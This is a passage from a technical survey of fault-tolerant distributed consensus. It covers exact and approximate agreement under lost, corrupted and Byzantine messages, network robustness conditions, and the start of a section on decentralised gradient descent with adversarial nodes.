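| Corruptions and additions | c − 1 per round | d per round |
| All three | ⌈c/2⌉ − 1 per round | ⌈d/2⌉ per round |

An adversary that can change the contents of messages but cannot delete or insert any cannot prevent exact agreement, even if it corrupts every message. Every node with input 1 sends a message to its neighbours, and every node that receives a message forwards it once. Nodes with input 0 send nothing unless they receive a message. The arrival of a message therefore shows that some node has input 1, even if the contents are scrambled. After enough rounds for a message to cross the network, every node knows whether any node has input 1, and they all output 1 if so and 0 if not.

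This method conveys only one bit per edge per round. Sending a gradient with a million 32-bit coordinates this way would take 32 million rounds.

The answer also depends on synchrony, because in an asynchronous network a silent neighbour may just be slow. *Distributed Computations in Fully-Defective Networks* (2022) shows that asynchronous nodes can still run any algorithm despite unlimited corruption if the network stays connected after the removal of any one link. Otherwise they can compute nothing of interest. The basic idea is to send a message along one route to mean 0 and along another to mean 1. The original method needed a leader chosen in advance, but *Content-Oblivious Leader Election in 2-Edge-Connected Networks* (2025) removed this requirement for nodes that know an upper bound on the network's size. These results still assume that the adversary cannot delete or insert messages,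 as *Efficient Counting and Simulation in Content-Oblivious Rings* (2026) states explicitly.

Additions alone are harmless because every node can send a message along every edge in every round, which leaves the adversary no unused edge on which to add one.

Nodes can overcome omissions by resending the message in every round. As long as some nodes have not received it, at least c links lead to them from nodes that have. The adversary can block only c − 1 of these links, so at least one more node receives the message in each round, and all nodes have it after at most n − 1 rounds.

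Corruptions and additions together defeat both simple methods. If silence means 0, the adversary can insert a message, and if every node always sends, it can change a 0 into a 1. Santoro and Widmayer's nodes instead send 0s in even rounds and 1s in odd rounds, along c separate routes to each neighbour. The adversary cannot stop the c genuine copies from arriving at the right time, and it can fake only c − 1. If it can also delete messages, the timing is no longer reliable and the receiver must follow the majority of copies. Each fault can then turn a true copy into a false one, so agreement requires that the adversary control fewer than half of the routes.

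### A hypercube with sixteen nodes

In the four-dimensional hypercube described earlier, d and c are both 4. Four omissions or two arbitrary faults per round make even a strong majority impossible, but all 16 nodes can agree if there are only three omissions or one arbitrary fault per round.

With three omissions per round, a broadcast takes at most six rounds, only two more than without any faults.

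The nodes can cope with one arbitrary fault by sending each bit repeatedly along several routes. Each node has a four-bit address that differs from each neighbour's in one bit. If node 0000 has to send a bit to its neighbour 0001, it can use the direct link or one of three detours, such as 0000 → 0010 → 0011 → 0001, each of which takes three rounds. If it sends the bit along all four routes in every round for four rounds, the direct link delivers four copies and each detour delivers two, making ten in total. The adversary can affect at most four of these, so at least six are correct and the receiver can take the majority value.

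This no longer works with two faults per round, however long the node keeps sending. After t rounds the receiver expects 4t − 6 copies, but up to 2t of them may be false, leaving as few as 2t − 6 true ones.

Santoro and Widmayer prove that every other deterministic method fails too. They use a bivalency argument, a technique that Fischer, Lynch and Paterson developed for asynchronous systems. A configuration, meaning the states of all nodes at the end of a round, is bivalent if both 0 and 1 are still possible outcomes. They show that the adversary can keep the system bivalent forever, here with four omissions per round.

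First, some starting configuration must be bivalent. If all inputs are 0 the outcome is 0, and if all are 1 it is 1. If the inputs change from 0 to 1 one node at a time and no configuration along the way is bivalent, then at some point changing the input of a single node, j, changes the outcome from 0 to 1. But the adversary can delete all four of j's messages in every round, so the other 15 nodes cannot tell which input j has. A strong majority is nine nodes, and any two groups of nine out of 16 share at least two members. At least one node other than j would therefore have to output 0 for one of j's inputs and 1 for the other, which is impossible because it cannot tell them apart.

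Second, the adversary can always move the system from one bivalent configuration to another. Suppose instead that every possible next configuration has a fixed outcome, 0 for some and 1 for others. We can turn any pattern of omissions into any other by restoring or deleting one message at a time, and each change affects only the node that receives the message. At some step, the change in that one node's state must change the outcome. The adversary can silence that node from then on, which leads to the same contradiction. The adversary can therefore keep the system bivalent in every round, so the nodes never decide.

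Two arbitrary faults can have the same effect as four omissions. Suppose node j has four neighbours, and two runs, A and B, differ only in j's state. In run A, the adversary lets two neighbours receive j's real messages and gives the other two what j would have sent in run B. In run B, it gives the first two what j would have sent in run A and lets the other two receive j's real messages. Each neighbour receives the same messages from j in both runs, so the other nodes cannot tell the runs apart, and j appears to equivocate although it is honest.

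Gafni and Losa (2023), in *Time Is Not a Healer, but It Sure Makes Hindsight 20:20*, connect this with Fischer, Lynch and Paterson's result that asynchronous nodes cannot guarantee consensus if one of them may crash. They show that, in a complete network of more than two nodes, this asynchronous system can solve the same problems, within a broad class that includes consensus, as a synchronous system in which a different node may lose its outgoing messages in each round. The same is true of a synchronous system in which every node may miss one incoming message per round. So if a budget limits only the incoming faults at each node, exact agreement cannot be guaranteed even when the limit is one omission per round, however many nodes there are.

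### Networks with a bottleneck

In hypercubes, rings and complete networks, c equals d, so there is no gap between the thresholds. In other networks, c can be much smaller than d. Suppose two groups of five nodes, each fully connected internally, are joined by a single link. Then c = 1 and d = 5, and Santoro and Widmayer's results do not settle whether agreement is possible with one to four omissions per round.

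Godard and Peters report that a 2011 proof settled this for agreement among all nodes by showing that c is the exact limit for omissions. The proof reduces the problem to two nodes. In the example, one omission per round lets the adversary block the single link in either direction. The two groups are then like two nodes where at least one gets its message through each round, but not always the same one. Two such nodes cannot agree, so the groups cannot either.

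Godard and Peters also prove more generally that, when the adversary is limited only by the number of omissions, counted in any way, all nodes can agree if and only if some node can reliably broadcast to all the others. The case where exactly one of two messages gets through is an exception, because the adversary must then delete a message in every round.

### Ten nodes and an apparent paradox

In a complete network of ten nodes, c and d are both 9. By Santoro and Widmayer's thresholds, all ten nodes can agree despite four arbitrary faults per round, but with five, agreement among even six nodes is not guaranteed. Yet if three Byzantine nodes send 27 false messages per round, the other seven can still agree, because ten nodes meet the 3m + 1 threshold for m = 3.

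The 27 false messages do less damage because they always come from the same three senders. The other seven nodes can always rely on the 42 messages they send each other, and the guarantee doesn't cover those three senders. If five faults always affected messages from the same sender, the other nine nodes could also agree by treating that sender as Byzantine. But if the five faults can move between senders, they can make any node appear to equivocate when its messages matter most.

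Schmid and colleagues show that moving faults do much less harm if the adversary cannot concentrate them on one node. In a network of ten nodes, suppose the adversary can corrupt at most two incoming and two outgoing messages per node in each round. It can then corrupt up to 20 messages per round, and all ten nodes can still agree in two rounds.

In the first round, every node sends its input to all the others. In the second, every node passes on everything it received. Each node then has ten reports of node p's input, counting p's own repetition and the receiver's own record. The adversary can corrupt at most two of these reports on the way from p and another two on the way to the receiver, so at least six are true. Every node can therefore recover every input by majority, and all ten nodes get the same list.

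For omissions, the limit can be four incoming and four outgoing messages per node. Then at most eight of the ten reports go missing, and those that arrive are true.

| Adversary's budget per round | Most messages affected | Who can agree |
|---|---|---|
| Three fixed Byzantine nodes | 27 | the other seven |
| Four arbitrary faults anywhere | 4 | all ten |
| Five arbitrary faults anywhere | 5 | not even six guaranteed |
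| Two arbitrary faults in and two out per node | 20 | all ten |
| Four omissions in and four out per node | 40 | all ten |

Schmid and colleagues prove that one round is never enough for agreement if every node may have at least one faulty incoming and one faulty outgoing message. Two rounds are still fewer than the four that agreement can require with three Byzantine nodes.

### How many nodes are necessary?

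Let r be the largest number of faulty incoming messages per node in a round, and s the largest number of faulty outgoing ones. Of these, up to rₐ and sₐ may be arbitrary faults, while the rest are omissions. In a complete network, Schmid and colleagues prove that deterministic agreement requires:

| Faults | Number of nodes |
|---|---|
| Omissions only | n > r + s |
| Arbitrary faults, with the same limit f in both directions | n > 4f |
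| A mixture, with rₐ/r = sₐ/s | n > r + rₐ + s + sₐ |

Known algorithms match all three bounds. If the two proportions in the last row differ, the bound applies to the largest mixture within the limits that makes them equal. Schmid and colleagues conjecture that the bound is exact in that case too.

For omissions, suppose there are only r + s nodes. The adversary can divide them into a group of r and a group of s and delete every message from the first group to the second. Each sender loses s messages and each receiver misses r, which is within the limits. Any node can be in the first group, so the adversary can hide any node's state from some of the others indefinitely, which is enough for a bivalency argument.

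Four nodes can tolerate one Byzantine node, but the bound for arbitrary faults shows that they cannot tolerate one arbitrary fault among the messages each node receives and one among those it sends. The proof resembles the one that connects copies of three programs in a ring. Here we place two copies of each of four programs, A, B, C and D, at the corners of a cube, so that each copy has one neighbour of each of the other three kinds. The four copies on the left face have input 0 and the four on the right face have input 1.

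Each face contains one copy of every program. Each copy has two neighbours on the face and receives its third set of messages from outside the face. The four nodes on a face therefore behave as they would in a network of four where each node has one corrupted incoming edge and one corrupted outgoing edge. So the nodes on the left face must decide 0 and those on the right face must decide 1. But the front face contains two nodes from each of these faces, and its four nodes must also agree, which is a contradiction. For larger f, each of the four nodes can simulate a group of f nodes, so 4f nodes are not enough either.

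### Senders that mislead only a few receivers

The limits so far allow every node to have faulty outgoing messages. Wang, Delporte-Gallet and colleagues (2015), in *Beyond One Third Byzantine Failures*, consider a complete network with b fully Byzantine nodes and m others that may each send false messages to at most d receivers per round, where d now stands for this limit and not the degree. The m nodes stay the same, but their receivers can change. Agreement is possible if and only if

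n > max(2m + d, 2d + m, b) + 2b.

For ten nodes, this formula gives the largest possible m:

| Byzantine nodes | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A system of ten nodes can therefore tolerate three Byzantine nodes and a fourth that sends one receiver a false message per round, even though more than a third of the nodes are then sending false messages. The fourth node computes correctly, so it, unlike the Byzantine nodes, must reach the same decision as the other six.

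Exact agreement needs fewer nodes when the set of unreliable senders is fixed. With no Byzantine nodes, 10 nodes are enough if the same three senders each mislead three receivers. If any node could mislead up to three receivers, and each receiver could still get at most three false messages, Schmid and colleagues' bound would require 13 nodes.

### Which limits fit random faults?

Schmid and colleagues argue that per-node limits also describe real networks better, because random losses increase with the number of links. In the earlier example of 40 nodes with a 10% loss rate, the per-node limits almost always held. Santoro and Widmayer's threshold allows only 38 lost messages per round, but the average round loses about 156 of its 1,560 messages. That average is about ten standard deviations above the threshold, so losses almost never stay within it.

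Schmid and colleagues also examine models that require some node to have reliable links to half the others throughout the run. At the same loss rate, a given link has only a 12% chance of working for 20 rounds in a row, so this assumption usually fails too. As the network grows, the probability that their own assumption holds approaches one for any loss rate below half. The probability that the alternatives they compare hold approaches zero, though for the reliable-link assumption this happens only if the run is long enough.

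An algorithm may still work when its assumptions fail, so these probabilities understate how well it might do in practice. They also depend on the losses being independent. In *Randomization Can Be a Healer*, Moniz, Neves and colleagues object that limiting failures per node avoids the hardest case, in which every message from one node fails. This can easily happen in a wireless network when a device moves out of range.

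They handle this case by letting nodes make random choices. In their algorithm, no two nodes ever decide differently, however many messages the network loses. At least k of the n nodes eventually decide with probability 1, provided that from some round on the number of omissions per round is at most

⌈n/2⌉(n − k) + k − 2.

With ten nodes, the randomised algorithm lets six decide despite 24 omissions per round, whereas the limit for deterministic algorithms is eight. If all ten must decide, the formula also gives eight, so randomisation helps only if some nodes may remain undecided. Randomisation also means that the nodes can't be certain to decide by any fixed deadline, and the algorithm handles only omissions.

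### Efficient algorithms for large networks

Many of these algorithms would be impractical in a large network. Santoro and Widmayer's nodes need to know the whole network to find separate routes, and in the two-round method for ten nodes, each node has to forward everything it received. More recent work looks for faster algorithms or for networks with fewer links, under different assumptions:

| | Network | Corrupted edges | Can they move? | Nodes covered |
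|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitron and Parter (2020) | c ≥ 2t + 1 | t in total | no | all |
| Fischer and Parter (2025) | complete | a fraction at each node | yes | all |
| Bafna and Minzer (2025) | specially designed, few links per node | a fraction of the total | no | most |

Hitron and Parter gave the first broadcast algorithms for general networks whose running time depends mainly on the diameter D, the greatest distance between any two nodes. In earlier algorithms, the number of rounds grew polynomially with the number of nodes, even against a single bad edge. Their algorithm for one bad edge takes about D² rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, and the nodes do not need to know the network's layout or diameter.

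Sending the message along three separate paths and taking a majority vote could be slower, because in some networks one of the three paths must have length of order D³. Hitron and Parter instead send the message through about D² overlapping subnetworks, each missing some edges. For every bad edge and every node, at least one subnetwork leaves out that edge but contains a fairly short path from the source to the node. The true message therefore reaches every node, and a second phase filters out false ones.

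With t bad edges, the number of rounds is (tD log n)^O(t), which grows very quickly with t. The number is much lower for expanders (networks without bottlenecks) if every node has enough neighbours.

Fischer and Parter (2025), in *All-to-All Communication with Mobile Edge Adversary*, allow the bad edges to change in every round but require a complete network. Their adversary can corrupt up to a fraction α of the edges at each node, much like Schmid and colleagues'. The difference is that each edge can carry only a short message per round, typically of about log n bits, so nodes cannot simply forward everything they hear. Error-correcting codes let a receiver reconstruct a message when some of its pieces are false. Fischer and Parter use them to simulate any algorithm written for a network without faults, one round at a time:

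| Largest α | When the adversary chooses edges | Rounds needed per original round |
|---|---|---|
| a small constant | in advance | constant, with random choices |
| exp(−√(log n · log log n)) | during the run | constant, with random choices |
| a small constant | during the run | order log n, deterministic |
| order 1/√n | during the run | constant, deterministic |

If α is constant, the adversary can corrupt a number of edges proportional to n² in every round. Fischer and Parter's 2023 method handles only about n and is slower. It sends information over many trees that share no edges, and an adversary that corrupts one edge at each node can break every tree. The older method can still tolerate more bad edges at a single node than some of the new algorithms can.

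Bafna and Minzer reduce the number of links instead. Each node in their networks has a fixed number of neighbours, however large the network, and a message takes roughly log n rounds to arrive. They start with a network whose nodes have more neighbours, then replace each node with a small network and connect these small networks with several parallel links. The nodes in each small network act as one, and majority votes correct most of the false messages between the small networks. Repeating the process reduces the number of neighbours each node needs.

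These networks can tolerate corruption of a small constant fraction ε of their links, but some honest nodes can no longer communicate reliably. Bafna and Minzer call these nodes "doomed" and prove that their fraction is at most polynomial in ε. No network with so few links could protect every node. If a million nodes have ten neighbours each, there are five million links, and an adversary that controls 1% of them can cut off 5,000 nodes.

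## Which networks allow approximate agreement under each kind of attack?

Two nodes that send each other a message in every round cannot reach exact agreement if an adversary can delete one of the two messages each round. They can still bring their values as close together as they like. A node that receives a value moves halfway towards it, and a node that receives nothing keeps its own. At least one message always arrives, so the gap at least halves each round. After ten rounds it is less than a thousandth of its original size.

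Distributed training needs only this approximate agreement. Charron-Bost, Függer and Nowak (2014), in *Approximate Consensus in Highly Dynamic Networks*, contrast a database transaction, which every machine must either commit or abort, with sensors estimating a quantity or vehicles aligning their directions, where close values are good enough. Close values are also good enough for model parameters, because two copies of a model that differ very slightly have nearly the same gradient if the cost function is smooth. Exact agreement would not last anyway, because each node then takes a gradient step on its own data and the copies move apart again. Fang, Dixit and colleagues therefore aim to bound how far apart the nodes' models are.

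When messages can only go missing, a complete network can tolerate roughly twice as many losses if it needs only approximate rather than exact agreement. Charron-Bost and colleagues prove that approximate agreement is possible if and only if, in every round, some node can reach all the others through working edges, either directly or through intermediate nodes. This node can differ from round to round. A complete network of n nodes meets this condition despite 2n − 3 lost messages per round, so ten nodes can tolerate 17, compared with 8 for exact agreement. With 18, the adversary can delete every message to two of the nodes, which then receive nothing from the others. Agreement may be slow. The general bound on the number of rounds grows as n^(n+1), but it grows only as n if every two nodes hear from at least one node in common in each round.

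False messages are harder to handle than lost ones because a node may include them in its average. The requirement of at least 3m + 1 nodes to tolerate m Byzantine nodes also applies to approximate agreement.

### Discarding extremes and averaging

The standard algorithm uses a trimmed mean at every node. It assumes that each node receives at most f false values per round. In each round, every node does the following:

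1. It sends its current value along all its outgoing edges.
2. It receives a value on each incoming edge.
3. It discards the f largest and the f smallest of the received values.
4. It averages the remaining values with its own, and the result becomes its new value.

A node with d incoming edges averages d + 1 − 2f values. Tseng calls an algorithm iterative if each node computes its new value only from its own and its neighbours' current values, and if the honest nodes' values stay within the range they covered in the previous round. In such an algorithm, nodes don't relay messages, remember earlier rounds or need to know the structure of the whole network. They also can't tell when the honest nodes have agreed, so they have to work out in advance how many rounds to run.

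Suppose A, B, C and D form a complete network, D is Byzantine and f = 1. The honest nodes start with 0, 4 and 8. Each receives three values and keeps only the middle one. D tries to keep A's value low and raise B's and C's.

| Round | Node | Own value | Received from honest nodes | Received from D | Value kept | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 4, 8 | −100 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | B | 4 | 0, 8 | 100 | 8 | 6 |
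| 1 | C | 8 | 0, 4 | 100 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | A | 2 | 6, 6 | −100 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | B | 6 | 2, 6 | 100 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | C | 6 | 2, 6 | 100 | 6 | 6 |

The gap between the honest values falls from 8 to 4 to 2. In this network, the gap at least halves in every round, whatever D sends. If the honest values are a ≤ b ≤ c, the node holding a keeps a value of at least b, and the node holding c keeps a value of at most b. All the new values therefore lie between (a + b)/2 and (b + c)/2, which are half as far apart as a and c. After ten rounds, the gap is below 0.01.

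D still affects the result. If it continues in the same way, the honest nodes converge on 6, although the mean of their inputs is 4. Approximate agreement requires only that the result lie between the lowest and highest honest inputs.

### Which networks can cope with Byzantine nodes?

In an incomplete network, the algorithm can get stuck even when nobody attacks it. The corners and edges of a cube form a network of eight nodes with three neighbours each. Its connectivity is 3, so by Dolev's result the nodes could reach exact agreement despite one Byzantine node. But suppose the four nodes on one face start with 0, the four on the opposite face start with 1, and all of them trim with f = 1. Each node on the first face receives 0, 0 and 1 from its neighbours. It discards the 1 and one of the 0s, and stays at 0. The nodes on the other face likewise stay at 1 forever.

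No other iterative algorithm would do better here. If a node holds 0 and receives 0, 0 and 1, the neighbour reporting 1 could be Byzantine and every honest node could hold 0. In that case the node's new value must be 0. Dolev's nodes avoid this problem by relaying messages along three separate paths, which iterative algorithms do not do.

Vaidya, Tseng and Liang (2012), in *Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs*, found the exact condition that a network must meet to tolerate f Byzantine nodes:

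The **node condition** applies to every way of setting aside at most f nodes as possibly Byzantine and dividing the others into sets L, C and R, where only C may be empty. In each case, some node in L must have at least f + 1 incoming edges from C and R together, or some node in R must have at least f + 1 from L and C together.

L and R are two groups of nodes with different values, and C contains any nodes in between. A node can discard f unusual values as false, but not f + 1. The condition therefore guarantees that at least one node receives values from enough nodes outside its group that it must change its own value. The cube fails the condition because each node has only one neighbour on the opposite face and would need two.

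Vaidya and colleagues prove that every iterative algorithm needs this condition and that the trimming algorithm always works when it holds. For the second part, they divide the honest nodes at the midpoint of their current range. The condition ensures that one half can influence the other step by step, because at each step some node not yet influenced has f + 1 incoming edges from nodes that already are. Trimming cannot remove the effect of all f + 1 values, so that node moves. If the influence takes l rounds to reach everyone, and α is the smallest weight that any node gives to a value it keeps, the gap shrinks to at most

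1 − αˡ/2

of its former size over those l rounds. For the four-node example, α = ½ and l = 1, so the bound is three quarters per round, while the gap actually falls to at most half. In a network where influence takes many rounds to spread, the guaranteed progress can be tiny.

The condition implies that n > 3f and, for f > 0, that every node has at least 2f + 1 incoming edges, but these two requirements are not sufficient. A complete network of seven nodes tolerates two Byzantine nodes. Vaidya and colleagues number the nodes 0 to 6 in a circle and remove the edge from each node to the one before it, which leaves every node with five incoming edges, the minimum for f = 2. If nodes 5 and 6 are Byzantine, the groups {0, 2} and {1, 3, 4} can now fail to agree with each other. Nodes 0 and 2 each have incoming edges from only two nodes in the other group, and nodes 1, 3 and 4 each have at most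 two because the other group has only two members.

A well-chosen network can allow approximate agreement with far fewer links than a complete network. In what Vaidya and colleagues call a core network, 2f + 1 core nodes are all connected to each other, and every other node has two-way links to all of them. With 100 nodes and f = 3, a core network needs 672 two-way links, compared with 4,950 in a complete network.

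All this assumes synchronous rounds. In an asynchronous network, f + 1 in the condition becomes 2f + 1, and n must exceed 5f.

### Faulty nodes that cannot equivocate

In a radio network, all of a node's neighbours may hear the same broadcast. A faulty node can then send a false value, but all its neighbours receive the same one. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, study networks with such "malicious" nodes. They use a version of the trimming algorithm called W-MSR, in which each node discards up to F received values above its own and up to F below, where F is the number of malicious nodes.

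High connectivity does not guarantee that W-MSR reaches approximate agreement. For example, a network can consist of two groups of 50 nodes, each fully connected internally, with every node linked to one partner in the other group. Its connectivity is 50, which is enough for exact agreement despite 24 Byzantine nodes if the nodes relay messages. But if all the nodes in one group start with the same value and all the nodes in the other start with a different one, W-MSR with F = 1 never reaches agreement, because each node discards the only value it receives from the other group.

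LeBlanc and colleagues instead measure a network's robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of nodes, at least one group contains a node with r or more incoming edges from outside the group. In these terms, the node condition requires the network to remain (f + 1)-robust after any f or fewer nodes are removed.

For malicious nodes, they needed to refine the definition. Suppose only two nodes in the two camps hear from enough outsiders to move, and both are malicious. They can refuse to change their values, and the camps stay apart. A network is (r, s)-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups, at least one of the following holds:

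- every node in the first group has at least r incoming edges from outside it,
- every node in the second group has at least r incoming edges from outside it,
- at least s nodes in the two groups combined have that many from outside their own group.

W-MSR tolerates F malicious nodes if and only if the network is (F + 1, F + 1)-robust. This robustness ensures that enough nodes can always change their values for at least one of them to be honest.

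LeBlanc and colleagues also prove that a complete network of n nodes is (r, s)-robust for every s if r is at most n/2, rounded up, and that no other network of n nodes is more robust. A complete network therefore needs 2F + 1 nodes to tolerate F malicious ones. For example, it needs seven nodes to tolerate three malicious nodes, but ten to tolerate three Byzantine nodes.

An example with seven nodes shows how equivocation can stop honest nodes from agreeing. Two honest nodes hold 0, two hold 1, and three nodes are faulty. If the faulty nodes can equivocate, they send −1 to the nodes at 0 and 2 to the nodes at 1. Each node at 1 then receives one 1, two 0s and three 2s. It discards the 2s as too high and the 0s as too low, and stays at 1. The nodes at 0 stay there for the same reason. If the faulty nodes must send everyone the same value, say −1, each node at 1 receives one 1, two 0s and three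 −1s. It discards only the −1s and averages its own 1 with the remaining 1, 0 and 0 to get 0.5, so the honest nodes' values begin to converge.

The number of malicious nodes may also be larger than F, as long as no honest node has more than F malicious neighbours. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that (2F + 1)-robustness is enough for approximate agreement in that case, and that some 2F-robust networks fail to reach it.

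Robustness is hard to check. LeBlanc and colleagues had no efficient method, and the 14-node network in their simulations has about 2.4 million pairs of non-overlapping groups to check. Building a robust network is easier, because an (r, s)-robust network stays that way when a new node joins with at least r + s − 1 incoming edges from existing nodes. *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) is about finding networks that are as robust as possible with the fewest edges.

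### Corrupted edges and the two camps

Tseng and Vaidya adapted the node condition to edge attacks. The adversary may corrupt any f edges in each round, and a node that misses a message substitutes its own current value. They prove that an iterative algorithm can reach approximate agreement if and only if the network satisfies:

A network satisfies **Condition P** if, however we remove up to f edges and divide all the nodes into L, C and R (only C may be empty), some node in L still has at least f + 1 incoming edges from C and R together, or some node in R still has at least f + 1 from L and C together.

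Condition P removes only edges, so every node belongs to one of the three groups, whereas the node condition leaves up to f nodes out of the groups.

To prove the condition is necessary, suppose it fails for some choice of L, C, R and removed edges. The adversary corrupts exactly those edges. Every node in L has the value 0, every node in R has the value 1, and any nodes in C have values between 0 and 1. On the corrupted edges, the adversary delivers −1 to nodes in L, 2 to nodes in R and values between 0 and 1 to nodes in C.

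A node in L then receives three kinds of value:

- at most f copies of −1, because the adversary corrupts at most f edges,
- at most f genuine values from C and R, because the condition fails,
- 0 from other nodes in L.

If the node receives both of the first two kinds, there are two possible explanations. The −1s may be false, in which case all nodes may hold values between 0 and 1, and the new value must be at least 0 to stay in their range. Or the values from C and R may be false, in which case the nodes really hold −1 and 0, and the new value must be at most 0. The node cannot tell which explanation is right, so its new value must be exactly 0.

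If it receives only one of these two kinds, there are at most f such values, and all of them could be false. Every node might then hold 0, so the new value must again be 0.

The nodes in R must stay at 1 by the same reasoning, and those in C stay between 0 and 1. The situation is now the same as at the start, so the adversary can repeat the attack in every round, and the values of the two groups never get closer. The argument applies to every iterative algorithm, including those that use a trimmed mean or a median.

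The faults in this proof stay in the same place, but Tseng and Vaidya's trimming algorithm also works against faults that move in every round, whenever Condition P holds. For iterative algorithms with a fixed total fault budget, moving faults therefore require no stronger network condition than static ones, although they can make exact agreement much harder.

Tseng and Vaidya also give an equivalent condition that is easier to picture. If any f edges are removed from the network, followed by up to f more incoming edges at each node, some node must still have a path to every other node. Charron-Bost and colleagues found the same requirement, a node with a path to every other, for lost messages. Protection against false messages requires extra edges because each node also discards genuine values when it trims.

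### A node that only listens

Tseng and Vaidya use a network of five nodes to show that high connectivity is not necessary either. Nodes A, B, C and D are all connected to each other. Node E has incoming edges from B, C and D but no outgoing edges, so the network's node and edge connectivity are both zero. The network still satisfies Condition P for f = 1.

At least one node must have two incoming edges from outside its camp after the adversary has corrupted one edge. If every node belongs to one of the two camps, there are four cases:

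| E's camp | Node that can move | Its edges from outside its camp | Left after one corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| E alone | E | 3 | at least 2 |
| E and one other | the other node | 3 | at least 2 |
| E and two others | either of the two others | 2 each | 2 for at least one of them |
| E and three others | the only node in the opposite camp | 3 | at least 2 |

The condition also holds when some nodes belong to neither camp.

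E doesn't need a route to the other nodes, because it can agree with them just by receiving their values. The cube, by contrast, has a connectivity of 3 but fails Condition P for f = 1. Its nodes can still agree exactly despite one arbitrary fault per round if they use Santoro and Widmayer's method. An iterative algorithm can therefore fail at approximate agreement in a network where a more complex algorithm can reach exact agreement.

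The example also shows that approximate agreement is a weak guarantee. E's input never affects the others, so if E held unusual training data, the group could agree on a model that did not reflect that data.

### How many nodes does a budget of three require?

In a complete network, these conditions reduce to a minimum number of nodes, which depends on whether the adversary can control up to three edges in total, three nodes, or three incoming edges at every receiver.

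**If the adversary can corrupt three edges in total, a complete network needs at least eight nodes.** Tseng and Vaidya prove that with up to f corrupted edges, every node needs at least 2f + 1 incoming edges, so a complete network needs at least 2f + 2 nodes. Suppose there are only seven nodes, and one holds 1 while the other six hold 0. The adversary changes three of the six messages to the first node into 2s. That node receives three 0s and three 2s, and has to stay at 1 because either set could be false. Each of the others can dismiss the single 1 it receives and stay at 0, so the nodes may never agree.

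Condition P also implies that eight nodes are enough. Let the smaller camp have k nodes, where k is at most 4. Each node has 8 − k incoming edges from outside the camp, so the adversary must corrupt 5 − k of them to leave it with only three genuine ones. Doing this for all k nodes takes k(5 − k) edges, which is 4, 6, 6 or 4 for camps of one to four nodes. The adversary has only three, so at least one node moves. In general, k(f + 2 − k) is at least f + 1, so 2f + 2 nodes are enough for any f.

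Tolerating three Byzantine nodes requires at least ten nodes in total, the 3f + 1 threshold that Vaidya and colleagues derive from their node condition. With nine nodes, the six honest ones can split into two groups of three. A node that holds 0 receives two 0s from its own group, three 1s from the other group and three −1s from the Byzantine nodes. Trimming removes the 1s and the −1s, so the node stays at 0. With ten nodes, seven are honest. If they split into two groups, the smaller has at most three nodes, so each of its members receives values from at least four honest nodes outside the group and cannot discard them all.

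If an adversary can corrupt three incoming edges at every receiver, the threshold for approximate agreement is thirteen nodes. Fang, Dixit and colleagues use this kind of budget, with b = 3. We can derive the general threshold of 4b + 1 by adapting the two-camps argument.

With 4b = 12 nodes, suppose six hold 0 and six hold 1. A node that holds 0 should receive five 0s and six 1s. The adversary changes three of the 1s into −1s, so the node receives three −1s, five 0s and three 1s. Either the −1s or the 1s could be false, so any iterative algorithm has to keep the node at 0. The adversary likewise changes three of the 0s sent to each node that holds 1 into 2s, so no node ever changes its value.

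With 13 nodes, the trimming algorithm always makes progress. Let μ be the median of all the nodes' values at the start of a round. A node above μ has at least seven others at or below μ. The adversary can alter three of their messages, so the node receives at least four genuine values at or below μ. It discards only the three lowest values it receives, so at least one value at or below μ survives. A node at or below μ already has such a value, namely its own. By symmetry, every node also averages in at least one value at or above μ.

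Each node averages seven values, all within the previous range. The highest possible new value is therefore (6 · max + μ)/7 and the lowest is (6 · min + μ)/7, so the gap shrinks to at most 6/7 of its former size in every round, whichever edges are corrupted in that round. After thirty rounds, the gap is below 1% of its initial size. For any b, the factor is 2b/(2b + 1).

In an incomplete network, (2b + 1)-robustness is enough for the same budget. Two lemmas by LeBlanc and colleagues imply that removing 2b incoming edges at every node of a network this robust still leaves some node with a path to all the others. The 2b edges account for b false values and b genuine ones lost to trimming at each node.

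| Budget of three | Nodes needed | General formula | Most false messages honest nodes receive per round | Who must agree | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges in total | 8 | 2f + 2 | 3 | all 8 | minimum from Tseng and Vaidya; sufficiency derived above |
| Byzantine nodes | 10 | 3f + 1 | 21 | the other 7 | Vaidya and colleagues |
| Incoming edges per receiver | 13 | 4b + 1 | 39 | all 13 | derived above |

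Edge attacks are therefore easier to withstand than node attacks if the budget counts edges in total, and harder if it counts them at each receiver. A network of ten nodes, for example, can tolerate four corrupted edges in total, three Byzantine nodes, or two corrupted incoming edges at every receiver.

The last two rows of the table differ even though each honest node receives at most three false messages in both cases. A Byzantine node adds a false value without removing any honest node's value, because its own value never counted. An edge adversary can choose which messages to falsify at each receiver. By picking messages from the opposite camp, it replaces three genuine values that would have moved the receiver toward that camp with three false ones.

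Under this last budget, exact agreement is impossible for any number of nodes, even if each receiver loses at most one message per round. Approximate agreement is still possible, and needs only 13 nodes to tolerate three corrupted messages per receiver. When nodes average their values, changing a few messages shifts the result by no more than the remaining gap between those values, and that gap keeps shrinking.

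## What can peer-to-peer optimisation guarantee against Byzantine nodes?

Nodes can train a model without a server by combining approximate agreement with gradient steps. In decentralised gradient descent, every node keeps its own copy of the parameters. In each round, node i averages its copy with those of its neighbours to get a vector yᵢ, then takes a gradient step on its own cost function:

new xᵢ = yᵢ − ηₜ · ∇fᵢ(yᵢ).

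Averaging brings the copies closer together, while each gradient step moves a copy towards the minimum of its own node's cost. Every copy converges to a minimum of the average cost if all nodes are honest, the network is connected, the averaging weights are balanced and the step size ηₜ shrinks at a suitable rate.

A single Byzantine node can control the result of this process by never changing its value. In *Distributed Optimization Under Adversarial Nodes*, Sundaram and Gharesifard (2016) prove that if the node can reach all the others, directly or through intermediate nodes, they all converge to the value it keeps sending. This happens because the honest nodes' gradient steps shrink to zero while the constant value continues to influence them.

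### A false cost function that looks honest

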